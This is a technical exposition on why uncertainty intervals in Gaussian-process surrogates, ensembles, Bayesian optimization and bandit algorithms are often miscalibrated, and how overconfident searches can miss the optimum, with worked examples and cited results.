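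A search can start with intervals that are too narrow. Jones constructed a function whose first few tested points happened to look smooth and almost quadratic, so the fitted model's standard errors were very small. The search then minimized a seemingly very cautious lower bound, the predicted mean minus five standard errors. Two further points showed that the function was rougher, and the standard errors grew. But between the first two points, where the true minimum lay, the bound stayed above the best value already found, so the search never went back there.

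Attempts to add the missing variance go back to a decomposition from 1992, according to *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (Rivera, 2026). When the data are normal and the kernel is of the right type, the actual error variance equals the error variance with known parameters plus the average squared difference between the predictions made with known and with estimated parameters. The usual plug-in formula estimates only the first part. The second part has no simple formula because predictions depend nonlinearly on the length-scale. *Spatial prediction variance estimation based on covariance penalty* (2014) notes that this makes the size of the underestimate hard to assess.

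One remedy is to simulate the uncertainty that comes from estimating the model's parameters, which the plug-in formula leaves out. Wang and Wall's 2003 method generates artificial data sets from the fitted model and re-estimates the parameters on each. It then makes predictions from the original data with each set of estimates, and the scatter of those predictions measures the missing uncertainty. Rivera tested this method on functions over a square, repeating each case 1,000 times with 36, 49 or 100 noisy measurements and predicting the function's true value at fixed locations. With the right kernel and measurements on a grid, the plug-in formula's 95% intervals at the center covered 91% of true values with 36 measurements and 94% with 100. A version of the simulated correction that doubles the added uncertainty covered 96% in both cases.

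The alternative is to average over the hyperparameters, as in the Bayesian version of the five-crash example. In *A comparison between Bayesian and ordinary kriging based on validation criteria*, Wieskotten, Crozet and colleagues (2023) tested averaging against plug-in kriging for mapping radioactivity in decommissioned nuclear buildings, where each measurement can be dangerous. They first simulated 100 data sets at each of several sizes, from 16 to 81 points, and compared squared errors with predicted variances. With the smallest data sets, errors and variances typically differed by a factor of 1.28 for plug-in kriging and 1.15 for averaging. With the largest, the factors were 1.04 and 1.06. Averaging was better mainly below about 40 points.

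Results were similar for real measurements from a reactor site at Marcoule, in France. For subsets of 20 measurements, the typical factor was about 1.6 with plug-in kriging and 1.2 with averaging, and on most metrics the methods converged at around 40 measurements. But in a third test, on a smooth mathematical function sampled at random places, averaging gave less reliable intervals than plugging in for data sets of up to about 50 points. Wieskotten and colleagues suggest that such small samples of this function do not look like draws from a Gaussian process. Averaging accounts for uncertainty about a model's settings, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

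### When the model itself is wrong

The choice of kernel sets an assumption about how smooth the function is. For two inputs a distance $d$ apart and a length-scale $\ell$, the common squared-exponential kernel gives a correlation of $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$ and describes infinitely differentiable functions. The exponential kernel gives a correlation of $e^{-d/\ell}$ and describes functions that are continuous but jagged.

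Suppose the true function follows the exponential kernel but the engineer assumes the squared-exponential one. She tests two points one length-scale apart, without noise, and predicts the value halfway between them. Her model puts a weight of 0.549 on each result and reports a standard deviation of 0.17. For any weights $\mathbf w$, the actual variance of the error is

$$k_*(x,x)+\mathbf w^\top K_*\mathbf w-2\,\mathbf k_*^\top\mathbf w,$$

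where the star marks covariances computed from the true kernel. This gives a standard deviation of 0.70, so her 95% interval covers only 37% of true values. Her prediction, on the other hand, is nearly as good as possible, since even the correct model would have an error of 0.68. An engineer who checks only prediction errors would find little wrong with the model.

Estimating the hyperparameters reduces this problem, because a shorter length-scale or a higher noise level can partly compensate for it. Rivera used simulations to measure how much of the problem remains. The next table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals at the center of the grid when the fitted kernel is squared-exponential and the true function is rougher.

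| True function | Plug-in, 36 points | Plug-in, 49 | Plug-in, 100 | Simulated correction, 36 | Simulated correction, 49 | Simulated correction, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable twice | 84% | 84% | 88% | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| Differentiable once | 76% | 79% | 82% | 87% | 88% | 85% |
| Not differentiable | 62% | 69% | 63% | 76% | 83% | 69% |

Over all locations and layouts, plug-in coverage for the roughest function ranged from 62% to 76%. The simulated correction helps, but it also underestimates the error because it generates its artificial data from the wrong model. More data did not reliably improve coverage. The error from estimating parameters shrinks roughly as $1/n$ when the kernel is right, but Rivera argues that the error from the wrong smoothness does not vanish as tests fill a region. Coverage stays poor if this second error shrinks no faster than the variance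 the model reports. At the center, with 100 points and the roughest function, the actual error variance was 4.3 times the reported one. That alone would reduce coverage to about 65%, close to the 63% that Rivera measured.

Engineers could estimate the smoothness from the data, but a few noisy points contain little information about it. Rivera notes that many practitioners therefore choose the smoothness from a short list of conventional values.

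A wrong prior mean also lowers coverage. Far from the data, the surrogate's prediction returns to the mean that the engineer assumed before any tests, and its standard deviation returns to its starting value. If the function's values there are really centered one standard deviation from the assumed mean, a 95% interval covers 83% of them, and at two standard deviations it covers 48%. The interval does not widen to compensate, because the variance formula does not depend on the prior mean. In *Imprecise Bayesian optimization*, Rodemann and Augustin (2024) varied the form and parameters of the prior's mean and kernel in simulated searches, and found that the mean's parameters affected the search most. They also found that when these parameters are wrong, their upper limit on cumulative regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, unless the resulting error stays within the model's variance.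 This upper limit allows for continuing losses but does not prove that they occur.

Wrong assumptions about noise can make intervals inaccurate at particular settings. If a program treats noisy measurements as exact, it reports zero uncertainty at every tested setting, even though a repeat would give a different result. If it assumes equal noise everywhere, its intervals can be too wide at some settings and too narrow at others. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for half the settings and 1.5 for the other half. The pooled estimate is about 1.12, and a 95% interval based on it covers nearly all outcomes at the quiet settings but 86% at the noisy ones.

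### Neural networks and ensembles

Neural networks have far more adjustable parameters than a Gaussian process has hyperparameters, so the first flaw, treating estimates as exact, is much larger for them. A linear model with $p$ coefficients shows why. If the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, fitting the model to $n$ results leaves an average squared residual of $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$, because the coefficients adapt to the noise in those results. On new results at the same inputs, the average squared error is $\sigma^2(1+p/n)$. An interval based on the training residuals is therefore too narrow, because it underestimates the noise and omits the error in the coefficients. With 25 coefficients and every input equally influential, a nominal 95% interval covers 73% of new results after training on 50 results, 87% after 100 and 94% after 500.

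Some networks predict a variance as well as a mean and learn both by maximum likelihood. For one training result $y$ with predicted mean $m$, the best-fitting variance is $(y-m)^2$. A network flexible enough to pass through every training result can therefore shrink its predicted variances toward zero. Engineers limit this by stopping training early or by checking against held-out results, but a small data set leaves few results to hold out.

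An engineer can instead train an ensemble of several networks from different random starting weights and use the spread of their predictions as a measure of ignorance. Write the error of member $j$ as $b+d_j$, where $b$ is common to all members and $d_j$ is specific to member $j$. The spread measures only the $d_j$, but averaging many members removes the $d_j$ and leaves $b$. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the average's error is twice the spread, so an interval of 1.96 spreads on either side of the average covers 67% of true values.

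Ensemble members share the most error where they have no data. Suppose every car in the training set has door panels of the same thickness, and let $x$ be the difference from that thickness. In a linear network, the simplest kind, training changes the weight on $x$ in proportion to the sum of each car's prediction error times its $x$. Since $x$ is zero for every car, the weight stays at its random starting value. The spread in the members' estimates of thickness's effect therefore depends only on the spread of the starting weights. If those have a standard deviation of 0.1 while real effects of thickness have a standard deviation of 1, a nominal 95% interval for the effect covers it about 15% of the time. Many engineers also add a penalty on large weights, which pulls this weight toward zero in every member until they all predict that thickness has no effect.

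Training each member on a different random sample of the cars doesn't help, because none of the samples contains a thicker panel. Deeper networks mix their inputs, so their disagreement in untested regions is harder to predict, but the data don't ensure that it matches the real uncertainty. In an ensemble of decision trees, each tree predicts the average of its outermost group of results for any value beyond the last one tested, so the spread stays the same however far that value is from the data.

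### Choosing the option that looks best

Intervals that are correct one at a time can still fail for the option that a program chooses. In the earlier example of ten equally good designs with 90% intervals, the interval for the lowest estimate covered the true score only 60% of the time. With 95% intervals, each estimate has a 2.5% chance of being too low for its interval to reach the true value, and the same argument gives a coverage of

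$$0.975^{10}\approx0.776.$$

The interval could also miss on the other side, but only if all ten estimates were far too high, which almost never happens. With a hundred such designs, coverage is 8%. Selection also magnifies existing overconfidence. If the reported standard deviations are half the true ones, the interval covers the true value 67% of the time for a design picked at random, but only 17% of the time for the best-looking of ten.

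Decision analysts call the underlying bias the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that requires neither normal nor independent errors. Let $\mu_i$ be the true values and $V_i$ unbiased estimates of them, let $c$ be the option with the lowest estimate and $b$ the option that is really best. For minimization, the argument runs

$$V_c-\mu_c\;\le\;V_c-\mu_b\;\le\;V_b-\mu_b.$$

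The left-hand inequality holds because no option's true value is below $\mu_b$, and the right-hand one because no estimate is below $V_c$. Since $V_b$ is unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so $V_c-\mu_c$ averages zero or less. On average, the chosen option turns out no better than its estimate, and usually worse. With equally good options and independent normal errors, it is worse than its estimate by an average of 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten.

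Clear differences between options weaken the curse. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 reported in the original paper a year earlier. When the options are two standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.21, and the program picks the best option 92% of the time. Clear differences also improve coverage. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (2026) considers a medical investigator who reports whichever of four outcomes has the largest estimated effect. The 95% interval for that outcome covers the true effect 90.4% of the time if all four true effects are equal, and 94.5% if one is three standard deviations ahead. Shared errors also weaken the curse, because if every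 estimate is too low by the same amount, picking the lowest does not favor the most mistaken. A surrogate may score thousands of neighboring designs, but their estimates share most of their errors, so the designs behave like a much smaller number of independent options.

Choosing between models can make intervals too narrow. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* also examines an investigator who fits several equally valid models and reports the one with the smallest estimated error. With 20 patients in each group, 95% intervals cover 92.1% of true effects when the investigator chooses among four models and 89.1% when choosing among sixteen. These figures assume that the error estimates are independent, so they overstate the problem for models fitted to the same data. An engineer who tries several surrogates and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals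 runs the same risk.

### Why a correct prior removes the optimizer's curse

Suppose the true values themselves vary from option to option, following a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and each estimate $V_i$ has error variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule then gives a normal distribution for each true value, with mean and variance

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(V_i-m),\qquad \frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

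The formula shrinks every estimate toward $m$, and it shrinks noisy estimates more. Extreme estimates are more likely to be partly due to luck, and on average the shrinkage removes exactly that part. The program chooses an option using only the data, and the distribution already takes all the data into account. Learning that the program chose option $c$ therefore adds no information about the true value of $c$.

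*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) cites an example in which drug effects have mean 0 and variance 1, and higher values are better. The estimates have error variance 4, so the shrinkage formula divides each one by five. Among ten such drugs, the highest estimate averages 3.4, while that drug's true effect averages 0.7.

Yekutieli also ran a simulation comparing intervals based on the correct prior with intervals based on a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible in advance. The simulation drew 100,000 true effects, most of them close to zero, and measured each with a standard error of 1. A statistical test then selected the 932 effects with the most extreme measurements. The intervals based on the correct prior covered 95.3% of these 932 effects. The intervals based on the flat prior covered 95.1% of all 100,000 effects but only 65.4%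 of the 932.

A flat prior is a strong assumption under selection, even though it may look neutral. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) points out that such a prior contains critical information about whether the true value lies where selection calls for a correction. Informative priors carry a different risk, which is that they can be centered on the wrong value. In simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), pulling estimates toward a fixed mean worked best when that mean was right and worked less well the further the true effects were from it.

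The argument also holds only if the model uses all the data. In another of Yekutieli's examples, a student's ability and the error in a test score each have variance 1, and the average ability is 0. For a student who scores 1, the best guess of ability is 0.5, even if only students with positive scores enter the study. But if each student retakes the test until the score is positive, and the study records only that last score, the best guess after a score of 1 is 0.10. A loop that reruns disappointing tests and stores only the good results would create the same problem.

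Correcting the estimate of the chosen option is a separate task from choosing well. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that in randomized experiments, the best correction depends on which of these the decision maker is trying to do. If all estimates are equally precise, pulling them toward a common mean leaves their order unchanged, so it improves the forecast but not the choice. If their precision differs, the order can change. For example, suppose two designs have estimated injury scores of 0.95 and 0.80, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.50. Under a prior with mean 1.20 and standard deviation 0.30, the corrected estimates are 0.96 and 1.09, so the first design now looks better.

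A Gaussian process is a prior over functions. If its mean, kernel and settings are all correct, its intervals keep their coverage even at inputs that an acquisition rule selects. In practice, the program estimates many of these from the same few results, and the acquisition rule then selects inputs where the errors make an option look too good.

### When small samples make intervals too wide

Some errors make intervals wider. In the five-crash example, the sample standard deviation exceeds the true one in about 41% of samples, and the engineer cannot tell from her data whether hers is one of them. In the example with a single tested point, using the shorter length-scale instead of the longer one gives intervals that cover 97.5% of outcomes over the two cases.

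Intervals also widen when the engineer assumes a rougher function than the true one. In the reverse of the two-point example, the true function is smooth and she assumes the exponential kernel. She then reports a standard deviation of 0.68, but her actual error is 0.26. Wieskotten and colleagues fitted several kernels to 144 tested points from a smooth test function. A kernel for functions that are differentiable only once explained 99% of the variation in held-out values, but its predicted variances differed from the squared errors by a factor of about 2.5. Averaging over its hyperparameters increased the factor to about 5.

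Some corrections make intervals too wide. Cross-validation avoids relying on the kernel by repeatedly setting aside part of the data, predicting it from the rest and using the errors to set the interval width. In Rivera's simulations, these intervals covered almost 100% of true values whether or not the kernel was right. When it was right, the plug-in intervals were only slightly too narrow, but the cross-validated intervals were 2.7 times as wide with 36 measurements and 3.4 times as wide with 100, partly because each held-out prediction uses less data than the final model does. Rivera's own correction multiplies the plug-in variance by a smoothed ratio of cross-validated to predicted error. At the center of the grid, it raised coverage for the roughest function to between 83% and 89%, but coverage was 97% to 99% when the kernel was already right.

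A broad prior has the same effect at the start of a search. If the engineer assumes that scores vary between designs with a standard deviation of 3 when it is really 1, her first intervals far from the tested designs are three times too wide. They stay too wide until the program has enough results to revise the standard deviation. Until then, the search uses runs on designs that a model with a more accurate prior would have ruled out.

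## Proofs that an overconfident search can miss the best choice

### A misleading first sample

Most search programs first estimate the surrogate's settings from the results so far, then choose the next evaluation as if those estimates were exact. Jones warned that a sparse first sample can make such a program grossly underestimate its error, and then stop too early or search too narrowly.

His most extreme example is a sine wave that the program happens to sample only at its crests. Every result is 1, so the estimated mean is 1 and the estimated scale is zero. The standard deviation at any input is the estimated scale times a factor that depends only on where the tests were, so it is zero too. The surrogate predicts 1 and expected improvement is zero everywhere, although the wave falls to −1 between the crests.

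The coincidence need not be exact. Suppose three results near the crests are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98, and the points are too far apart for their results to be correlated. The usual formulas then give a standard deviation of 0.011 for a distant input, so the true minimum is about 180 standard deviations below the predicted mean. Expected improvement is at most about 0.0012 and is highest near the point that gave 0.98. A program that stops when expected improvement falls below 0.01 would stop at once and miss an improvement of 1.98.

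Expected improvement eventually found the true minimum of the deceptive test function described earlier, where a search using a bound of five standard errors never did. It first had to search almost exhaustively around the best starting point, because the standard errors were too small for distant points to score well.

Jones proposed a "one-stage" method that does not estimate the settings from the observed results alone. It assumes that the function reaches some target value at an untested point, re-estimates all the settings under that assumption, and calculates how probable the observed results would then be. It next tests the point where the assumption is most credible. In the sine example, assuming a lower value somewhere forces the estimated scale above zero. The method took 15 evaluations to reach the right valley of the deceptive function. A two-stage search that maximized the probability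 of improvement for many targets at once took only 10, but it can still fail on the sine wave.

### When a fixed prior guarantees success

A search that never enters some region cannot reliably find the minimum of every continuous function, because the minimum could be in that region. Törn and Žilinskas proved in the 1980s that a method finds the minimum of every continuous function if and only if its evaluations eventually come arbitrarily close to every point. Convergence proofs therefore depend on whether a search keeps returning to neglected regions.

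Vazquez and Bect (2007) proved in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* that expected improvement converges to the optimum if the program keeps the Gaussian process's mean and kernel fixed and the kernel has the No-Empty-Ball property. This property means that the standard deviation at a point shrinks to zero only if evaluations come arbitrarily close to that point.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the search never enters a certain ball. The standard deviation at the ball's center then stays above some positive number, and so does the expected improvement there. But infinitely many evaluations in a bounded region must accumulate somewhere, and where they do, both the standard deviation and the expected improvement approach zero. At some steps, then, the highest expected improvement anywhere is arbitrarily close to zero. At such a step the center of the ball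 would have scored higher, so the search would have evaluated it, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem covers every function in the kernel's reproducing-kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains functions about as smooth as the model's predicted means. It also covers almost every function drawn at random from the prior, although these draws are rougher and have zero probability of being in the RKHS. Vazquez and Bect left open whether the result extends to all continuous functions. They also noted that the theorem still applies if a program estimates its kernel settings from a first batch of results, provided it never changes them afterward.

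The proof needs uncertainty that stays positive in untested regions, but not uncertainty of the right size. A search whose fixed scale is far too small will still arrive eventually. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, showed how long "eventually" might be. For noise-free functions of $d$ variables and a kernel that is at least moderately smooth, the gap between the best result and the minimum shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of evaluations. Halving this bound takes twice as many evaluations with one variable and 64 times as many with six. The bound also contains the factor

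$$(B+\sigma)\,\frac{\tau(B/\sigma)}{\tau(-B/\sigma)},\qquad \tau(z)=z\,\Phi(z)+\varphi(z),$$

where $\sigma$ is the model's scale and $B$ a limit on the function's norm. With $B=1$, the factor is 26 if $\sigma$ is 1, about 1,750 if $\sigma$ is 2.5 times smaller, and over 100 million if it is five times smaller. These are worst-case limits, and real searches may do far better.

### How estimating the scale can stop a search

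Most programs re-estimate the scale after every result, and Locatelli showed in 1997 that this can prevent convergence. According to Bull, he proved it for a Brownian-motion prior, which describes continuous but very jagged functions. When the search is over an interval, expected improvement with this prior converges if the prior's parameters are fixed, but may not if they are estimated.

Bull extended the failure to all the standard kernels of finite smoothness. His theorem assumes noise-free results, a scale estimated by maximum likelihood and length-scales confined between fixed limits. For any small $\varepsilon$, there is then a function in the RKHS and a gap $\delta>0$ for which

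$$P\big(f_{\text{best},n}-\min f\ge\delta\ \text{ for every } n\big)>1-\varepsilon .$$

The probability refers to the program's random choices, such as where it places the initial evaluations. On this function the search almost certainly never comes within $\delta$ of the minimum, however long it runs.

The cause is the division by $n$ in the scale estimate. The model's standard deviation is $\hat\sigma_n u_n(x)$, where $u_n(x)$ depends only on the tested locations and the length-scales. The maximum-likelihood formula given earlier sets $\hat\sigma_n^2=Q_n/n$, where $Q_n$ is the sum of squared deviations from the estimated mean, adjusted for correlations among the tested points.

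For given length-scales, $Q_n$ is the squared norm of the smoothest function that passes through all the results, apart from a constant. Every new result adds a constraint, so $Q_n$ never falls. But the true function also passes through all the results, so $Q_n$ cannot exceed that function's squared norm, $B^2$. The estimated scale is therefore at most $B/\sqrt n$, and it shrinks toward zero even in regions the program has not tested.

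The scale estimate $Q_n/n$ fails for functions smoother than the model's typical draws, because their later results are so predictable that they add almost nothing to $Q_n$. When the function is drawn from the model, each result adds new variation, so $Q_n$ grows in proportion to $n$ and $Q_n/n$ converges to the true scale.

Bull's counterexample is a smooth function with a flat floor at height 0 and a plateau at height 1. Once the program has tested the floor, its best result is 0. Gaps between tested points on the floor always offer some chance of a slightly lower value, but a point on the plateau can improve on that result only if the function drops by more than 1 there. As a rough illustration, suppose $Q_n$ has leveled off at 4, a gap on the floor has predicted mean 0 and $u_n=1/n$, and an untested spot on the plateau has predicted mean 1 and $u_n=1$.

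| Evaluations | Estimated scale | Expected improvement, plateau | Expected improvement, floor | Plateau, scale fixed at 0.63 | Floor, scale fixed at 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.00007 | 0.0032 | 0.015 | 0.0063 |
| 160 | 0.16 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0004 | 0.015 | 0.0016 |

With a fixed scale, the plateau's score soon exceeds the floor's, and the search returns to the plateau. With the estimated scale, the plateau's score falls exponentially while the floor's falls only as a power of $n$, so the plateau's score never exceeds the floor's.

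Bull proves that the search therefore tests the plateau only finitely many times, so it almost certainly never enters some patch of it. He defines a second function, identical to the first except for a smooth pit in that patch, where it reaches its minimum of −1. The search gets the same results from both functions, so it evaluates the same points and never finds a value below 0.

### Bull's two repairs

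One repair is to drop the division and set $\hat\sigma_n^2=Q_n$. Since $Q_n$ never falls, the scale no longer shrinks, and Bull proves convergence at the same rate as with a fixed prior. The fixed-prior result gives one error bound for all functions of a given norm, but this one does not, because a function can look nearly flat at every tested point and have a spike elsewhere. The program also needs a special rule, such as choosing its next points at random, for when all results are equal, as on the crests of Jones's sine wave. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$ would still fail, because the failure theorem applies whenever $Q_n$ is multiplied by a factor that shrinks faster than $1/\log n$.

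Dropping the division makes the intervals too wide when the model is right. If the function is a draw from the Gaussian process, $Q_n$ is about $n$ times the true variance, so the intervals are about $\sqrt n$ times too wide, or ten times after 100 evaluations. Bull concedes that the estimate is "certainly unusual" for anyone who believes the model. Here, calibration on typical functions requires a different scale from a guarantee for untypical ones.

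The other repair leaves the intervals unchanged but has the program test a uniformly random point with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and otherwise make its usual choice. Bull proves that this works even with the shrinking scale, and that for kernels of finite smoothness its worst-case rate is almost the best possible for any method. He mentions 0.1 and 0.01 as values of $\varepsilon$ that others have considered. In a search with forty evaluations, a value of 0.01 gives only a 33% chance of at least one random test. A value of 0.1 gives four random tests on average, but four tests have only a 4% chance of hitting a pit that fills 1% of the region.

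Bull also notes that his counterexample, though a reasonable function to minimize, is "highly atypical" as a Gaussian process. It is constant on whole intervals, and the model gives such functions a probability of zero. Someone who trusts the model completely has no reason to worry about them, but an engineer might if their injury score is capped and therefore flat over part of the range.

### A fixed kernel can fail too

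The common squared-exponential kernel lacks the No-Empty-Ball property. This kernel describes analytic functions, whose values on any short interval determine them everywhere. *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* (Yarotsky, 2012) proves that with this kernel, any infinite set of distinct evaluations, however tightly clustered, drives the variance to zero over the whole search interval, so the model becomes certain even about points far from every evaluation.

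He then showed that expected improvement can produce such a cluster. His example uses the interval from −1 to 1, the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2}$ with no estimated settings, and the function $-e^{-x^2}$, which has its minimum of −1 at zero. The search starts at zero, and the table shows how the next nine evaluations closed in on zero in his numerical test.

| Evaluation | Expected improvement when chosen | Side of zero | Distance from zero |
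|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | left | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.13 | right | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.025 | right | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.0013 | left | 0.1 |
| 6 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | right | 0.0036 |
| 7 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | left | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | 2.2 × 10⁻²² | right | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 9 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | left | 4.1 × 10⁻²² |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | right | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The program chooses the point with the highest expected improvement, so by the sixth evaluation the model predicted an average gain of at most a few millionths anywhere in the interval. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 decimal digits, but Yarotsky needed 300 to compute the table.

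The search has not failed so far, because it started at the minimum. It fails when the function is altered where the search does not evaluate it. Adding a narrow, smooth dip between 0.3 and 0.7 that reaches −2 leaves all ten evaluations unchanged. Yarotsky's theorem guarantees that the evaluations converge to zero, so there is some dip of this kind that the search never samples. The altered function is infinitely differentiable but no longer analytic, so it lies outside the kernel's RKHS. The result therefore does not contradict Bull's convergence theorem for fixed priors, which covers the squared-exponential kernel only for functions inside that space.

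Yarotsky is cautious about what his result means in practice. He studied only one variable and the simplest form of the algorithm, and realistic searches may test too few points for the long-run behavior to matter. Occasionally testing a point from a fixed sequence that fills the interval would also restore convergence. He still recommends rougher kernels such as the Matérn family, partly because tightly clustered points cause numerical trouble early in a search.

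These counterexamples don't contradict convergence proofs that rely on a correct model, because those proofs don't cover them. For example, *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (Wang, Wang and Chiang, 2025) establishes improved error bounds for expected improvement, with and without measurement noise, assuming the function fits the Gaussian process prior.

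### Getting stuck on the worse option

Similar failures arise when a program chooses repeatedly from a short list of options. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines, and they call each option an arm. They usually measure results as rewards, so from here on higher values are better.

Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 50%. A greedy program tries each once and afterward always picks the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, A fails and B succeeds. A's average is then 0, and B's can never fall to 0 because it includes a success, so the program picks B in every later round. This case alone lowers the expected number of successes by 0.02 per round, or 20 over a thousand rounds. A good exploring algorithm's regret, its expected shortfall from always picking the best option, grows only with the logarithm of the number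 of rounds.

More initial trials help less than this example suggests. Suppose the program knows that B succeeds exactly half the time and tries A ten times. The chance that all ten trials fail is only 0.01%, but the program will also permanently abandon A if it succeeds four times or fewer, and the chance of that is 17%. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved the first general results of this kind. For two options, the greedy rule's probability of failure scales with the difference between their average rewards, and it essentially lacks the exponential decline in the number of initial samples that the all-failures argument suggests.

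Their main theorem concerns intervals. They modeled customers who read earlier reviews, choose one of two products and leave a review themselves. Each customer rates a product by some value inside an interval around its average, with a half-width proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ after $n$ reviews. The interval contains the true average with probability at least $1-e^{-2\eta}$. If $\eta$ stays constant, the probability that all but a few customers choose the worse product is at least $e^{-O(\eta)}$, no matter how many customers there are. Even customers who always use the top of the interval cannot escape this. Their regret over $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

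$$T\,e^{-\Omega(\eta)}+\eta ,$$

so the bound on the share of rounds lost stops shrinking unless $\eta$ grows with the logarithm of $T$.

A 95% interval corresponds to an $\eta$ of about 1.5, and the logarithm of a million is 13.8. If $\eta$ has to match that logarithm, a loop that runs for a million rounds needs intervals about three times as wide. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so this comparison is rough, but it does show that ordinary calibration at a fixed level cannot guarantee success in a long loop, because the loop may never collect the data needed to correct a single unlucky miss.

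Using the bottom of the interval is no better than being greedy, but even a few customers who use the top help everyone. If they make up a fraction $q$ of all customers, the second term of the bound becomes $\eta/q$ and the first stays the same. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) extends the case for deliberate exploration to settings where individual users may already explore for themselves.

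A greedy program can recover from a wrong estimate when its options are linked. If it knows that the success rates of A and B add up to 110%, learning that B succeeds half the time reveals that A succeeds 60% of the time, so it will switch to A. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the exact condition for greedy programs to succeed when there are finitely many possible reward functions. It defines a decoy as a function whose best option has the same average reward under the true function, where another option is better. If the program's model allows a decoy, then after one initial sample of each option the program has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's best option forever. If the model allows none, the program's regret grows only logarithmically.

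Bull's and Yarotsky's constructions have the same form, with the sign reversed because they minimize. The function without the pit is a decoy for the function with it. The two functions have the same value at the point the search chooses, so observations there cannot distinguish them.

Slivkins and colleagues found that decoys exist for almost all problems in which the reward is a linear or polynomial function of the option, or merely changes at a limited rate between options. Greedy programs do better when each round brings a user with different characteristics. If rewards depend linearly on those characteristics and users are diverse enough, serving them makes the program vary its choices enough to replace deliberate exploration.

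A large number of good options also protects a greedy program. Suppose each of twenty nearly optimal options has an independent 30% chance of never looking worse than the alternatives. The probability that bad luck makes the program abandon all twenty is then 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) proves that when there are at least $\sqrt T$ options, a greedy program that considers only about $\sqrt T$ of them, chosen at random, has regret of order $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. This regret is an average over problems drawn from a prior, and no algorithm achieves a better rate.

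### Thompson sampling with approximate distributions

Thompson sampling explores at random but can still lock in on a poor choice. Its draws come from the model's distributions, which programs can only approximate when the model is complicated. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that a small approximation error can cause regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

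The construction is simple with two options. Suppose option 1 is better, but the model assigns a 95% probability to option 2 being better, and the approximation deletes the other 5% and rescales what remains. The error is commonly measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the approximate and exact densities. Here the ratio is 1/0.95 wherever the approximation is not zero, so the error is $\ln(1/0.95)$, or about 0.051. A program that samples from the approximation always picks option 2. If the prior treats option 2's reward as independent of the difference between the two options, the results from option 2 give no information about which is better. The probability therefore stays at 95%, the error stays at 0.051, and the program never tries option 1.

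The smaller this kind of approximation error is, the more strongly the prior must favor the wrong option for the search to fail permanently. For an error of 0.01, the prior must give the wrong option a 99% chance of being better. If the prior is calibrated, the version where that chance is 95% fails in one problem out of twenty.

Phan and colleagues also simulated a more familiar fault, distributions that are too narrow. Option 1 had an average reward of 0.6 and option 2 had an average reward of 0.5, both with noise of 0.2. The prior means ranked them in the wrong order, at 0.1 for option 1 and 0.9 for option 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. One program sampled from the exact distributions, and another multiplied their standard deviations by 0.3. In the first round, the exact program has a 13% chance of picking option 1, and the overconfident program has about a 0.008% chance. Once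 the overconfident program estimates option 2's average reward correctly at 0.5, its chance of trying option 1 is about 0.4% per round, compared with 21% for exact sampling. At that rate, it has only about a one-in-three chance of trying option 1 at least once in 100 rounds. Over 1,000 repetitions of 100 rounds, the overconfident program mostly chose option 2, and its average regret was higher than that of exact sampling.

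Multiplying the standard deviations by 4.5 also increased regret, because the program kept choosing the worse option after the data had revealed the better one. Phan and colleagues proved that when an approximation is too narrow, adding occasional random choices makes the regret per round become negligible over time, even if the approximation error is large. The probability of a random choice can shrink over time, as long as the sum of the probabilities across rounds grows without limit. For example, a probability of $1/t$ in round $t$ meets this condition and leads to only about seven random choices in the first thousand rounds. In the simulations, adding random choices reduced the regret of the overconfident program but did not help the one that explored too much. It also helped two common approximation methods, small ensembles and variational inference, in a problem with 50 options and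 3,000 rounds.

The theorems show that a small approximation error does not guarantee low regret. The proofs use approximations constructed to cause high regret, so they do not show that the approximations used in practice have the same flaw.

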